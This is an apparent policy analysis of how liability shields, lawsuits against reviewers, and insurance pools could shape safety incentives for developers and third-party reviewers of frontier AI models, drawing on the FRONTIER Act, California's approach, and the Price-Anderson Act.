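If approval fully shields a developer from liability, the developer's only incentive to take precautions comes from the reviewer, so a reviewer who would be good enough under a partial shield could be far too weak under a full one. Liability can also encourage precautions that a reviewer can't see at the time of approval, such as responding quickly when someone finds a jailbreak six months later.

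The example assumes that the developer pays for accidents even when it was careful, as can happen in product liability. In a negligence case, a careful developer might owe nothing, so the precaution could save it as much as 10. Half a shield would reduce that saving to 5, still more than the 3 the precaution costs. But victims would have to prove that the developer had skipped the precaution, and if they succeeded less than 60% of the time, skipping it would cost the developer less.

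A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its liability for a very large disaster is limited even without a legal shield. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most 15%. In the example, that would reduce the saving from the precaution to 0.75. Full liability is therefore a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. This is a good reason to have a reviewer who can block a model, but it does little to justify shielding the developer from smaller claims as well.

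### What a shield can buy

The best argument for a shield is that it gives developers a reason to cooperate. A developer that volunteers for review gives up time and exposes its secrets, and legislators who cannot pass a mandatory law may have little else to offer. In the example, a developer that takes the precaution still faces average damages of 5. A shield that halves those damages would save it 2.5, so it would accept a review that cost less than that.

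A liability shield also gives companies more certainty about their legal risk. After a disaster, a jury may find it hard to imagine how reasonable a decision looked beforehand, and juries in different states may disagree. A company that knows which steps will protect it can plan accordingly and may find it easier to raise money.

If the law requires a review, though, it does not have to limit developers' liability to get their cooperation. Developers may still fear that the documents they hand over will help people sue them. A rule like the one that protects legal advice that banks share with regulators would ease that fear without taking compensation away from victims.

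A liability shield gives developers another reason to choose lenient reviewers, since any reviewer's approval would bring the same protection. Even a strict reviewer's approval could keep protecting the developer after people found new ways to misuse the model.

Treating approval as evidence, as California now does, avoids most of these problems. A jury can decide how much weight to give a review based on how thorough it was and whether the company told the reviewer everything it knew.

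A narrow exemption from liability would still be fair. Suppose a reviewer forbids a developer to update a safeguard until more tests are finished, and an attacker gets through the old version in the meantime. The developer should not be liable for the resulting harm, provided it had told the reviewer about the weakness. Otherwise, a binding veto could force a company to choose between breaking the law and being held liable for negligence.

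### Whether people can sue the reviewer

Victims might sue a reviewer for carelessly approving a dangerous model, and a developer might sue a reviewer for carelessly blocking a safe one. Private certifiers have faced claims from injured people before. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. Government reviewers have more protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the US government over how the FAA had checked the designs of aircraft.

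Few private reviewers could afford full liability. A 30-day review by six people costs about $500,000 if each person costs $1 million a year. If the reviewer had a 0.1% chance of owing $1 billion, its expected liability would be $1 million, twice the cost of the work. A nonprofit such as METR would have to refuse to do the review, and a large firm might approve only models that posed almost no risk.

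The FRONTIER Act makes licensed reviewers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that results from willful misconduct, and the victim must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Victims of a billion-dollar cyberattack that injured nobody could not sue the reviewer even if it had lied. Careless reviewers could still lose their licences, which would probably worry a firm that earned most of its income from reviews.

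The immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, but apparently not a developer's lost sales after an unfavourable report. A reviewer might therefore face much more legal risk from criticizing a rich client than from approving a dangerous model. Congress could correct this by also protecting honest criticism. It could let victims recover a limited amount from a careless reviewer, perhaps ten times its fee, and remove the limit for fraud. For a $500,000 fee, the limit would be $5 million. That would compensate very few victims of a catastrophe, but it would give the reviewer a reason to be careful, and the developer would remain responsible for the rest.

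### Insurance

An insurer would have to pay for a careless approval, so it has a reason to prefer strict reviewers. If it covered the whole loss of 1,000 in the earlier example, it could charge 5 less for a model with the precaution than for one without it. The developer would then spend 3 to save 5, just as it would without insurance. If the premium were the same either way, the insured developer would have no financial reason to take the precaution. The insurer therefore has to know whether the developer took it, and could learn this from a good outside review.

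The insurer has a financial interest in preventing losses only up to the policy limit. If the policy paid only 100, the precaution would save the insurer 0.5 on average, and the discount would be too small to matter. Insurers also have little experience to help them price the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a single widely used model could harm many of their customers at once.

The US nuclear industry has dealt with some of these problems by sharing the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant carries private insurance, and the operators of all the reactors contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. A similar pool for frontier AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would help pay for their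 accidents.

Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability partly because companies were reluctant to build plants without a limit. AI developers have a weaker case for a limit because they have already built frontier models without one. The FRONTIER Act would not require them to carry insurance. Congress could add a requirement to buy insurance or join an insurance pool, and keep developers liable for any damage above the insured amount.
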